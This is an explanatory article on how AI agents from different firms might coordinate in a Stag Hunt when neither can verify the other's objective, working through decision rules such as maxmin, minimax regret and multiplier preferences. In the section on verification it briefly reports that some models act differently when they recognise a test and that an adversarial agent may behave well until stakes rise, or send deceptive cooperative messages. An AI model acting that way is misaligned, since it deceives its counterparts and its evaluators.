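# Ambiguity-averse coordination between AI agents that cannot verify each other's objectives

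## What is the problem, and what does it mean to be averse to ambiguity?

Coordination under ambiguity is a problem in game theory and decision theory. Two parties would both gain by acting together, but each also has an option that benefits it without the other, and neither can assign a reliable probability to what the other will do. An ambiguity-averse party treats not knowing this probability as a reason for caution, in addition to the ordinary risk of a bad outcome. People, firms and states have long faced this problem. AI agents, which are programs that plan, act and observe the results in a loop, now face it too because companies have begun to let them deal with outsiders.

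Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a manufacturer's fulfilment agent could arrange a joint production run. The retailer's agent would cancel its orders with other suppliers, and the manufacturer's agent would turn away other customers to keep the production line free. If both do so, each owner earns far more than usual. If only one does, its owner gains nothing and is left with empty shelves or an idle line. Either agent can instead carry on with ordinary business, which brings a modest profit whatever the other does.

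AI agents already handle one side of this arrangement. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, describe agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and agents from HappyRobot that negotiate rates with freight carriers. Suppliers are still represented by people, and carriers mostly are too. Reid and colleagues regard negotiation between a purchasing agent and a supplier's agent as a near-term extension of a working system.

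### Why neither agent can check the other's objective

Each agent would benefit from knowing its partner's type, meaning the objective or disposition that determines how the partner plays. (Words such as "objective" and "belief" refer here to patterns in what a program does and don't imply an inner life.) An agent could ask its partner, test it or inspect it, but each method has problems.

Asking works when the parties already know that their interests coincide. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that a party that announces a cooperative plan and expects to be believed has every reason to carry it out. But this argument assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. If a manufacturer would profit from a stranded retailer, by raising the price once the other suppliers had gone, its agent would send the same friendly message as an honest one.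 Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it among the standard explanations of why rational parties end up in damaging conflict.

Tests show how an agent behaves, but many different objectives can produce the same behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to distrust results from classic cooperation games. Language-model agents react strongly to how a game is framed, even when the framing doesn't change the payoffs. The games are probably in their training data. An agent that is poor at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A long record of real interactions is better evidence, but Reid and colleagues warn that an adversarial partner can easily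 manipulate it, for example by behaving well until the stakes rise.

The remaining option is to inspect the other agent, but Reid and colleagues observe that at the boundary between two organisations, neither side can look into the design, configuration or running state of the other's agent. Knowing which model the partner uses would not be enough, because copies of the same model can have different objectives. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, gives the example of two copies of Anthropic's model Claude with identical weights, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for identifying agents across organisations, therefore requires that outsiders be able to check both the model and the prompt actually running. Owners have commercial reasons to refuse,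 since a prompt may contain the highest price they would pay. Even a successful check would establish only which system is running, not what it will pursue in a situation its prompt does not cover.

Checking also uses resources. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that each agent in any group of language-model agents in effect decides how much of a limited budget to spend on verifying its peers. An agent that stops before it is certain has to act on incomplete information. *How to Count AIs* predicts that such agents will "hedge and protect", as people do, and Reid and colleagues advise organisations whose agents meet strangers on the open internet to assume that any stranger may be adversarial. If the partner was in fact willing to cooperate, this caution loses some of the benefit of cooperating. The Stag Hunt is the simplest game for working out how much is lost.

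### The Stag Hunt and its threshold

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters need one another to catch a deer but any of them may run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, which moves only if both row. The worst outcome for either man is to row alone. In the game, each player chooses Stag (cooperate) or Hare (play safe). A player receives c if both play Stag, s for playing Stag alone, and h for playing Hare, where c > h > s.

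| Own action | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | c | s |
| Hare | h | h |

Hare is a safe action in the strict sense that its payoff does not depend on what the partner does. Many writers let the payoff vary a little, for instance because a lone hare hunter has no competition, but a constant payoff simplifies the arithmetic.

Let p be the probability that the partner plays Stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of pc + (1 - p)s, and Hare pays h for certain. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the cooperation threshold:

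p* = (h - s)/(c - s)

Stag has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the partner plays Stag is above p*. The numerator is what a player loses, compared with playing Hare, if it plays Stag and its partner doesn't. The denominator adds to that loss the gain, c - h, if both play Stag. For example, if each company earns c = 10 from the joint run, h = 4 from ordinary business and s = 0 from preparing for the run alone, the possible loss is 4 and the possible gain is 6, so p* = 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. An agent that cares only about expected profit should then prepare for the joint run if it thinks its partner is more than 40% likely to do the same.

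The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one in which both players choose Stag and one in which both choose Hare. In each, the players make definite choices, and neither gains by switching alone. The Stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives each player a higher payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does best against a partner equally likely to choose either action. For Stag to be risk-dominant, (c + s)/2 must exceed h, which is equivalent to p* being below one half.

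The two properties can favor different choices. In Skyrms's example, hunting stag together has a payoff of 4, hunting hare 3 and hunting stag alone 0, so a player needs 75% confidence that the partner will hunt stag to justify doing the same. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal therefore hunts hare. Dafoe and colleagues use payoffs of 1, 0 and -1.2 for the same outcomes, which also make hunting hare risk-dominant, though narrowly.

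| Game | c | h | s | p* | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer and manufacturer | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | Stag |
| Dafoe and colleagues | 1 | 0 | -1.2 | 0.55 | Hare |
| Skyrms | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | Hare |

In the game between the retailer and the manufacturer, Stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Even a 50% chance that the other agent cooperates would justify playing Stag, because its expected payoff would be 5, while Hare guarantees 4. Risk dominance therefore cannot explain why a cautious agent might play Hare in this game.

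Clifton separates two motives for refusing to cooperate. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and fear is what it saves by defecting on a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both are positive, so a player does better by defecting whatever its partner does. That game is not the model here because beliefs about the partner don't affect the choice. In the game between the retailer and the manufacturer, greed is 4 - 10 = -6 and fear is 4 - 0 = 4, so an agent has a reason to defect only if it doubts that its partner will cooperate.

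Repetition can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, so the Stag Hunt fits a wider range of business dealings. Skyrms takes a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Each round has a 60% chance of being followed by another. Two players who cooperate until someone cheats can expect 2/(1 - 0.6) = 5 each in total. A permanent defector who meets one of them gets 3 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 4.5, and the victim expects 1.5. Two permanent defectors expect 2.5 each. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation and defection to defection, so the prospect of future rounds removes the gain from cheating a cooperator. A player still needs to trust its partner, and on these numbers it must be two-thirds confident that the partner will cooperate before it starts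 out cooperating itself.

### Risk, ambiguity and the belief set

Everything so far has assumed that the agent has a number for p. An agent faces risk when it knows the relevant probabilities, as with a fair die, and ambiguity when it does not. In the 1950s, scholars disagreed about whether this difference should affect anyone's choices, because the statistician Leonard Savage had shown that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as though every uncertain event had a definite probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not choose that way and, after reflection, do not wish to.

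Ellsberg's simplest case uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball wins $100. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but prefer the 50-50 urn whether they bet on red or black. No probabilities can explain both preferences, because red and black would each have to be likelier in the 50-50 urn than in the other, while the two probabilities must add up to one in each urn.

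A single urn with three colours produces the same conflict. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of drawing each colour, the first preference requires r > b, while the second requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that yellow wins in both, and Savage's "sure-thing principle" holds that a change common to both options should not reverse a preference.

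Ellsberg's evidence was informal: he put hypothetical questions to colleagues and other acquaintances and ran no controlled experiment. Some of them, the economist Paul Samuelson included, kept to the axioms. Savage himself was among those who broke them and wanted to stand by their choices. (How language models answer the same question is a separate matter.)

The preference for the urn with known contents is ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, a dislike of variable payoffs, because a risk-averse person who thought both urns were fifty-fifty would be indifferent between them. It also differs from pessimism, since according to Ellsberg many people in ambiguous situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than in their best estimates, rather than expecting the worst. He traced ambiguity to the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information, and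 listed "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the things likely to appear ambiguous. An agent from another company, met for the first time, fits that description well.

The agent has a belief set, the set of probabilities it considers possible, instead of a single probability. In the three-colour urn, the chance of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of red is exactly 1/3. In the joint production run, suppose the retailer's agent puts the chance that its partner cooperates between 0.3 and 0.9. This range could arise if the manufacturer may have given its agent either of two objectives. An agent set up to look after long-term accounts would keep its side of the plan nine times in ten, and one set up to maximise this quarter's margin would do so three times in ten. If w is the probability of the first objective, the chance of cooperation is 0.3 + 0.6w. The retailer's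 agent has no basis for choosing a particular w, so every value from 0.3 to 0.9 remains possible.

Over that range, the expected payoff of Stag runs from 3 to 9, while Hare gives a certain 4. The threshold of 0.4 lies inside the range, and the retailer's agent would reach it if w were only 1/6. The agent therefore cannot tell from its information which action is better, and its choice depends on how it uses the whole set. Maxmin expected utility, for example, values each action by its lowest expected payoff over the set.

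As an agent observes a partner, it narrows its set of plausible beliefs about that partner, just as draws from an urn narrow the range of mixes the urn could contain. At a first meeting the agent has no observations, so this set comes from its designers or its training. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers these baseline assumptions about unknown partners a property of agents worth studying, and says they may heavily influence how easily others can exploit an agent.

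### Doubt about goals, actions and beliefs

A range such as 0.3 to 0.9 describes what the partner may do. It can come from uncertainty about the partner's objective, its action given that objective, or its beliefs about the agent making the estimate. Discussions of trust between AI systems often fail to distinguish these sources. Dafoe and colleagues similarly treat understanding preferences, behaviour and beliefs about beliefs as separate problems.

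Sometimes agents fail to coordinate only because one does not know the other's objective. In one game that Dafoe and colleagues describe, two researchers each choose a problem to work on. One prefers a particular problem whatever the other does, and the other is happy with either so long as they work together. If the flexible researcher knows this preference, they can choose the same problem and both do well. If not, the flexible researcher may choose the other problem, and both do worse.

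The Stag Hunt is harder, because a partner with a known and entirely friendly objective can still reasonably play either action. Even if the retailer's agent could verify that the manufacturer's payoffs are exactly 10, 4 and 0, both equilibria would remain. Coordination can also fail through simple misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues note that two organisations may attach different meanings to a message field such as "deadline" or "authorised", so that each agent acts correctly on its own reading but the joint plan fails.

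The retailer's agent is also unsure of its partner's beliefs, because the manufacturer's agent is in the same position and cannot read the retailer's prompt. If the manufacturer's agent has the same payoffs and maximises expected profit, it will reserve the line only if it thinks the retailer's agent is at least 40% likely to cooperate. The retailer's agent therefore has to estimate how likely the manufacturer's agent thinks it is to cooperate, which depends in turn on what the manufacturer's agent thinks the retailer's agent believes. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow because each can easily know the other's mind, but that a thousand people could not.

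These doubts call for different remedies. If the range of 0.3 to 0.9 reflects only ignorance of how the manufacturer set up its agent, reading that agent's prompt would narrow it to 0.3 or 0.9. If the manufacturer's agent clearly aims for the joint run but hesitates because it cannot tell what the retailer's agent aims for, reading the prompt would not help, and the retailer would have to open its own agent to inspection.

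## Which decision rules choose the safe action?

The retailer's agent has to choose before it can settle any of these doubts. Suppose that its belief set stays fixed at 0.3 to 0.9 and that it can't gather more evidence. The payoffs are still 10, 4 and 0, with a threshold of 0.4. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this position. On these numbers some of them lead to Hare and others to Stag, although all of them start from the same doubt. (What happens when two such agents face each other, and whether the rules are rational, are separate questions.)

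### Judging each action by its worst case

Two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out the best-known rule, maxmin expected utility, in the 1980s. In symbols, the value of an action f is

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where C is the belief set, u(f) is the payoff of the action and E_P is the expected value under the probability P. The agent picks the action with the highest J. This is 3 for Stag and 4 for Hare, so it plays Hare. In any Stag Hunt with a constant Hare, a maxmin agent plays Stag only if the lowest probability in its set reaches the threshold p*.

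The retailer's agent therefore rejects an equilibrium that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The top of the range does not affect its decision, so it would still choose Hare if the range ran from 0.3 to 1. If a second manufacturer's agent cooperates with a probability between 0.42 and 0.50, Stag is worth at least 4.2 and the retailer's agent cooperates. It therefore accepts a partner that is at most 50% likely to cooperate after rejecting one whose range has a midpoint of 60%.

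Under total ignorance, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest expected payoff of Stag is s, the payoff of cooperating alone. Since s is below h in every Stag Hunt, a maxmin agent that knows nothing about its partner always plays Hare, however large the prize c is. With a range of 0.3 to 0.9, raising c from 10 to 14 would make the agent switch to Stag, because Stag's lowest expected payoff would then be 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, which is above h.

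### Weighing the worst case against the best

The maxmin rule can forgo a large potential gain for a slightly better worst case. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) compares an action whose expected utility lies between 4.8 and 6 with one whose expected utility lies between 4.7 and 950. A maxmin agent chooses the first because its minimum expected utility is 0.1 higher.

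The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between maxmin and considering only the best case. For each action, the agent multiplies the lowest expected payoff by a weight a, multiplies the highest by 1 - a, and adds the two. It then takes the action with the highest total. A weight of 1 gives maxmin, and a weight of 0 counts only the best case. In the example with 950, the agent takes the second action unless a is above 0.9998.

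For the retailer's agent, Stag is worth 3a + 9(1 - a) = 9 - 6a, which is at least 4 as long as a is no more than 5/6. So the agent can give the worst case up to five times the weight of the best case and still cooperate. Under total ignorance, Stag is worth 10(1 - a), and the limit falls to 0.6. With the same degree of pessimism, say a = 0.75, the agent chooses Stag in the first case and Hare in the second.

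### Minimising regret

Minimax regret also guards against a bad result, but it judges an action by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best action available in the same circumstances. Maximin considers only the worst outcome an action may have. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, and that they yield the same choice only in special cases.

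If the true probability is 0.3, Hare beats Stag by 4 - 3 = 1. If it is 0.9, Stag beats Hare by 9 - 4 = 5. Over the whole range, Stag's largest regret is therefore 1 and Hare's is 5, so the agent plays Stag. In general, Stag's largest regret is proportional to the distance from the bottom of the range up to p*, and Hare's is proportional to the distance from p* to the top. An agent that must choose one action outright therefore plays Stag whenever the midpoint of the range is at least p*.

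One could also measure regret against what the partner actually did, instead of against each probability. Playing Stag alone yields 4 less than Hare, and playing Hare beside a willing partner yields 6 less than Stag. The largest expected regrets are then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for Stag and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for Hare, so the rule still chooses Stag. When the agent has a single probability, minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility (*Smart Transformations*, 2015), so this version of the rule adds nothing.

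When a minimax-regret agent knows nothing about its partner, the midpoint is one half, the probability that defines risk dominance, so the agent plays the risk-dominant action. That action is Stag in the retailer's game but Hare in Skyrms's game, where the threshold is 0.75. The table applies three rules to four belief sets in the retailer's game.

| Range for the partner's cooperation | Maxmin | Weighted rule, a = 0.75 | Minimax regret |
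|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.50 | Stag | Stag | Stag |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| 0 to 1 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | Hare | Hare | Hare |

In this game, minimax regret gives the same answer as the weighted rule with a = 0.5, because both compare the midpoint of the range with p*. This is because there are only two actions, one of which has a constant payoff. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with four options in which the equally weighted rule ranks the fourth first and minimax regret ranks the second first. The review explains that an option's regret depends on the consequences of all the other options.

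For this reason, an option that the agent rejects can still change its choice. Suppose that the retailer's agent can also place a bulk order for the manufacturer's standard goods. The order is worth 12 if the manufacturer carries on with ordinary business, and nothing if it clears its line for the joint run. At a probability of 0.3, the order has an expected payoff of 8.4, which raises the regret of Stag from 1 to 5.4 and that of Hare from 0 to 4.4. At 0.9, the regret of Hare is still 5, and that of the order is 7.8. The largest regrets are now 5.4 for Stag, 5 for Hare and 7.8 for the order, so the agent switches from Stag to Hare. A maxmin agent would have played Hare with or without the bulk order.

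Wu and Jennings (2013), in *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards*, used regret to assign rescue workers to tasks in a disaster area where nobody knows the probabilities of fire, flood or debris. Their algorithm looks for the assignment with the smallest worst-case loss over all the beliefs the team might hold. However, the team members share one goal, and their uncertainty is about the tasks. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, come closer to the retailer's problem because they apply the rule to games in which players do not know one another's types and have no probabilities for them.

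### Distrusting a best guess

The rules so far treat every probability in the set alike. An agent may instead have a best guess that it only partly trusts. The retailer's agent might settle on 0.6, for instance, which is the figure it gets if it considers the manufacturer equally likely to have given its agent either of the two objectives. Multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001, describe how such an agent could choose. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gives the formula as

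V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θR(p‖q) }

Here q is the best guess and p is any alternative. The relative entropy R(p‖q) measures how far p is from q and is zero when the two are the same. The parameter θ expresses how much the agent trusts its guess. Strzalecki describes the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent, who picks p to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for moving away from q. A higher θ increases this penalty. When θ is infinite, the opponent has to choose q, and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

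The minimum has a closed form, which for Stag with a best guess of 0.6 is

V(Stag) = -θ ln(0.6e^(-10/θ) + 0.4)

At θ = 10, Stag is worth about 4.77. The opponent lowers the probability of cooperation from 0.6 to about 0.36, giving an expected payoff of 3.56, and the penalty for this change adds 1.21. At θ = 5, the opponent lowers the probability to about 0.17, and Stag is worth only 3.66. Hare is worth 4 in both cases because its payoff is constant. The agent therefore chooses Stag at θ = 10 and Hare at θ = 5, switching at a θ just under 6.

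A value of θ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the payoffs. Strzalecki shows that if all the payoffs double, θ must also double to keep the agent's choices the same. An agent with a fixed θ therefore becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. At θ = 10, the retailer's agent joins a venture with payoffs of 10, 4 and 0. If the payoffs were 20, 8 and 0, it would value Stag at about 7.3, below the safe payoff of 8, and refuse, even though the odds and the threshold are unchanged. Under the other three rules, scaling all the payoffs doesn't change the agent's choice.

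Anyone who sees this agent play Hare could mistake its ambiguity aversion for risk aversion. Strzalecki points out that when all bets depend on events without known probabilities, an agent with multiplier preferences behaves just like a more risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. The difference appears when the agent can also bet on known odds. At θ = 5 it refuses Stag with a best guess of 0.6, but it would give up a certain 4 for a lottery that pays 10 with a known probability of 0.6, which it values at 6.

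Ordinary risk aversion can also produce the safe action. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if the set of beliefs that favour it grows whenever the decision-maker becomes more risk-averse. When only two things can happen and neither action is better in both, an action is safer exactly when its payoffs lie within the range of the other's. Hare meets this condition because 4 lies between 0 and 10. If the retailer valued each payoff at its square root, the payoffs would become 3.16, 2 and 0, and the threshold for playing Stag would rise from 0.4 to 0.63. Stag would no longer be risk-dominant, and even the minimax-regret agent, whose probability range has a midpoint of 0.6, would play Hare. The calculations for the other rules therefore hold only if 10, 4 and 0 measure how much the owner values each outcome, not just dollars.

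### When tossing a coin helps

In some situations, an agent can protect itself against ambiguity by choosing its action at random. In Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, a bet on either colour might have no chance of winning. But a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler build this into their theory with an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which an agent that is indifferent between two actions likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

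Tossing the coin does not help a maxmin agent in the retailer's game. If the agent plays Stag with probability m, the lowest expected payoff is 3m + 4(1 - m) = 4 - m, which is highest when m is zero. Mixing helps in the urn example because each bet does well exactly when the other does badly. Hare has the same payoff in every case, so it cannot offset Stag's low payoffs in this way. More generally, under another of the axioms, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call certainty-independence, mixing each of two actions with the same constant payoff, in the same proportion, never changes which action the agent prefers.

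The result depends on Hare paying the same in both cases. Suppose instead that Hare brings the retailer 5 if the manufacturer also plays Hare, but only 3 if the manufacturer cooperates by clearing its line. If the probability of cooperation is between 0.3 and 0.9, the lowest expected payoff is 3 for Stag and 3.2 for Hare. An agent that plays Stag one time in six can expect 4.17 whether its partner cooperates (10/6 + 3 × 5/6) or not (5 × 5/6). This is higher than the lowest expected payoff of either pure action, so a maxmin agent that can randomise will sometimes cooperate.

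Once Hare's payoff varies, more ambiguity can push an agent towards Stag. Pease and Whitmeyer observe that a larger belief set may contain new beliefs under which the safer action does especially badly. With Hare payoffs of 5 and 3, suppose an agent can't randomise and puts the probability that its partner plays Stag between 0.35 and 0.40. Its lowest expected payoff is 3.5 from Stag and 4.2 from Hare, so it plays Hare. If the range widens to 0.35 to 0.90, the lowest expected payoff from Hare falls to 3.2 while Stag's stays at 3.5, so the agent switches to Stag even though it knows less about its partner.

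Under minimax regret, randomizing helps even when Hare always yields 4, because the regret from playing Hare is zero when the partner is unlikely to cooperate but large when cooperation is likely. Under total ignorance, an agent that plays Stag with probability m has a regret of 4m if the partner defects and 6(1 - m) if the partner cooperates. Its maximum regret is lowest at m = 0.6, where both equal 2.4, compared with 4 for always playing Stag and 6 for always playing Hare. If the agent knows only that the probability of cooperation is between 0.3 and 0.9, it plays Stag with probability 5/6.

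### When no action is safe

Many coordination problems, unlike the Stag Hunt, offer a cautious agent no safe action, and worst-case reasoning then gives it very little guidance. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, studies games in which each player knows its partner's possible types but has no probabilities for them. He starts with the simplest worst-case rule, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes.

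One of his examples is a street with four meeting places, LL, L, R and RR, in that order. The gaps between neighbouring places are 10, 9 and 8. Two people each pick a place. They want above all to meet, but each would rather meet close to his own starting point, which the other doesn't know. Suppose the first person goes to LL from some starting points and to RR from the others. Wherever the second person goes, he may fail to meet the first, so all four places have the same worst outcome. He is therefore indifferent between them under Wald's rule, even though he is certain to meet nobody at L or R.

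If the players are this indifferent, almost any combination of plans can be an equilibrium. Nehama proves that with m places, n players and at least t types of each player, more than (1 - 1/m^(t-1))^n of all possible combinations of plans are equilibria under Wald's rule. For the street, with four places, two players and four starting points each, this lower bound is about 97%. In one of these equilibria, everyone walks to whichever end of the street is farther from where they start.

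Nehama's remedy, MINthenMAX, is to choose the action with the best worst outcome and to break ties by the best outcome. He shows that breaking ties by the second-worst outcome instead would make the choice depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose Alice wants to go to a concert with Bob, and would get 2 from hearing Bach with him, 1 from hearing Stravinsky with him and 0 from going alone. One type of Bob will choose Bach and another will choose Stravinsky. Both concerts have a worst outcome of 0, and the second-worst outcomes are 2 for Bach and 1 for Stravinsky, so Alice picks Bach. Now suppose she divides the Bob who likes Stravinsky into two types, according to which of two soccer teams he supports. Her possible payoffs become 2, 0 and 0 from Bach and 0, 1 and 1 from Stravinsky. The second-worst outcomes are now 0 and 1, so she switches to Stravinsky, even though Bob's soccer team doesn't affect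 her payoffs. Under MINthenMAX she picks Bach in both cases, because its best outcome is 2 and Stravinsky's is 1.

Nehama requires that a rule for such games never rank an action lower when it is at least as good in every case, that it ignore how the cases are labelled, and that its ranking stay the same when one case is split into two with the same payoffs. Any rule that meets all three requirements depends only on the worst and the best outcome of each action, and MINthenMAX is the one that breaks the most ties while respecting Wald's ranking. The number of types therefore doesn't affect the choice. An agent that considers nine friendly types of partner and one hostile type possible reasons just as it would with one of each. Nehama accepts this because he assumes that the agent has no information about how likely the types are, and he expects a player who has such information to use it.

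On the street, the rule leaves only a few equilibria. In each, there is a set of meeting places, and every player goes to the one nearest his starting point. A set can be an equilibrium only if each place in it is the favourite of at least one type of every player. A single place always qualifies, and then the players are sure to meet. LL and RR together also qualify, but then two players who start in different halves of the street miss each other. All four places together qualify too, and then everyone stays where he is and players meet only if they start at the same spot.

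Doubt about types makes these poor equilibria possible. Nehama shows that enlarging the players' sets of types never removes an equilibrium and may add some. If even one player's preferences are known, the only equilibria left are those in which everyone goes to the same place. Partial knowledge can have the same effect. For example, if one player starts at LL or L and the other at R or RR, no two places can each be the favourite of some type of both players, so again only these equilibria remain. There are still several of them, and the players need some way to settle on the same one.

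These results apply to players who do not randomize. If Alice could go to the Bach concert with probability 1/3 and to the other concert otherwise, her expected payoff would be 2/3 with either type of Bob, which is better than the worst case of either concert.

In the Stag Hunt, MINthenMAX is as cautious as Wald's rule. If one possible type of partner plays Stag and another plays Hare, the worst outcomes are 0 for Stag and 4 for Hare, so the agent plays Hare with no tie to break. In Nehama's analysis of trade, by contrast, a failed attempt loses nothing. A buyer and a seller announce prices at the same moment, and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer values the item at 30, and the seller may ask either 15 or 35. If the buyer bids 35, he may have to pay 35 and lose 5. If he bids 15, the worst he can do is get nothing, which is also what he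 gets by staying out. Bidding 15 has the better best case, so he takes part. Likewise, the agent in the Stag Hunt would play Stag if s were equal to h. The retailer's agent stays away from the joint run because it would be left with empty shelves if the run failed, and a partner that promised to cover this loss would remove that reason.

MINthenMAX doesn't cover how a player should revise a bare set of types when new information arrives, and Nehama says he knows of no reasonable way to define this. His model therefore can't be used for games in which players learn about each other as they take turns, or to work out how much a player should give up to reduce its doubt about a partner. This limitation matters for agents that could check on each other.

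## Does caution on both sides destroy the cooperative equilibrium?

The calculations above gave the retailer's agent a fixed belief set and took the manufacturer's behaviour as given. But the manufacturer's agent also has to choose, and it has the same doubts. In an ordinary equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the other's action and fully trusts that prediction. Mutual Stag is such an equilibrium in every Stag Hunt. Here neither agent is sure of its partner, so we need to know how much distrust there can be before mutual Stag stops being an equilibrium.

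### Correct forecasts that nobody fully trusts

Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, define an equilibrium for players of this kind. Each player forecasts what its partner will do, and the forecast may include only actions that are best for the partner, given the partner's own beliefs. The player gives this forecast a weight of 1 - d. It divides the remaining weight, d, between the worst and the best outcomes that the partner's action could bring, with a share a for the worst and 1 - a for the best. In a simple version of the model, the value of an action is

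V = (1 - d) × (expected payoff under the forecast) + d × [a × (lowest payoff) + (1 - a) × (highest payoff)]

The number d measures how much ambiguity the player perceives, and the number a measures how pessimistically it responds. When d is 0, a two-player game has its ordinary equilibria. When d is 1, the forecast has no influence, and the formula becomes Hurwicz's weighted rule under total ignorance. When a is 1, the player follows maxmin with a belief set that depends on the forecast. For example, if d is 0.6, a maxmin player that forecasts Stag considers any chance of cooperation between 0.4 and 1 possible.

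Papers on this model use alpha in opposite ways. In the 2013 paper, alpha stands for pessimism, as a does here. In Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2008), *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, and Eichberger and Kelsey (2007), *Are the Treasures of Game Theory Ambiguous?*, alpha is the share that goes to the best outcome, so a high value means optimism.

A player in this model can be deterred by something it does not expect to happen. Eichberger and colleagues give the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Suppose each firm would earn 4 if the monopolist accepted the newcomer, and each would lose 6 in a price war. The monopolist does better by accepting the newcomer after entry, and the newcomer forecasts this correctly. But a fully pessimistic newcomer still puts weight d on a price war. It values entry at 4(1 - d) - 6d = 4 - 10d, so it stays out when d is above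 0.4. In an ordinary equilibrium with the same forecast, the newcomer would enter however much it would lose in a price war.

Game theorists disagree about whether an equilibrium should allow for such fears. A stricter definition by the economist Kin Chung Lo requires every action a player considers possible to be a best response for its partner. A player that expects mutual Stag then has no reason to worry about Hare, and the cooperative equilibrium always survives. Eichberger and colleagues reject this definition for their purpose because it nearly always leads back to the ordinary equilibria. Their own definition lets a player doubt whether its partner will choose a best response. Eichberger and Kelsey say such doubts may concern the partner's rationality or the player's own understanding of the game. The second kind of doubt fits an agent that cannot see its partner's objective, since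 an action that makes no sense under one objective may be the best under another.

### How much distrust mutual Stag can withstand

Suppose an agent forecasts that its partner will play Stag. The worst payoff from Stag is s and the best is c, so Stag is worth

(1 - d)c + d[as + (1 - a)c] = c - da(c - s)

Hare is worth h, so Stag is still a best response only if da ≤ (c - h)/(c - s) = 1 - p*. If the agent instead forecasts Hare, Stag is worth s + d(1 - a)(c - s), so Hare is still a best response only if d(1 - a) ≤ p*.

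The product da is in effect the probability an agent gives to its partner playing Hare when the agent expects Stag, and d(1 - a) is the probability it gives to its partner playing Stag when it expects Hare. In the joint production run, p* is 0.4, so mutual Stag survives only if da is at most 0.6 for both agents, and mutual Hare survives only if d(1 - a) is at most 0.4 for both.

| Ambiguity d | Pessimism a | da | d(1 - a) | Equilibria that survive |
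|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Both |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 | Mutual Hare |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | Mutual Stag |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Mutual Stag |

Caution on both sides does not always destroy the cooperative equilibrium. Even two maxmin agents can cooperate in this game if each puts at least 40% weight on its forecast that the other will. When doubt is strong, strong pessimism leaves only mutual Hare as an equilibrium, while strong optimism leaves only mutual Stag. Doubt can't remove both equilibria at once, because da and d(1 - a) would both have to exceed their limits. Those limits add up to 1, while da and d(1 - a) add up to d, which is at most 1.

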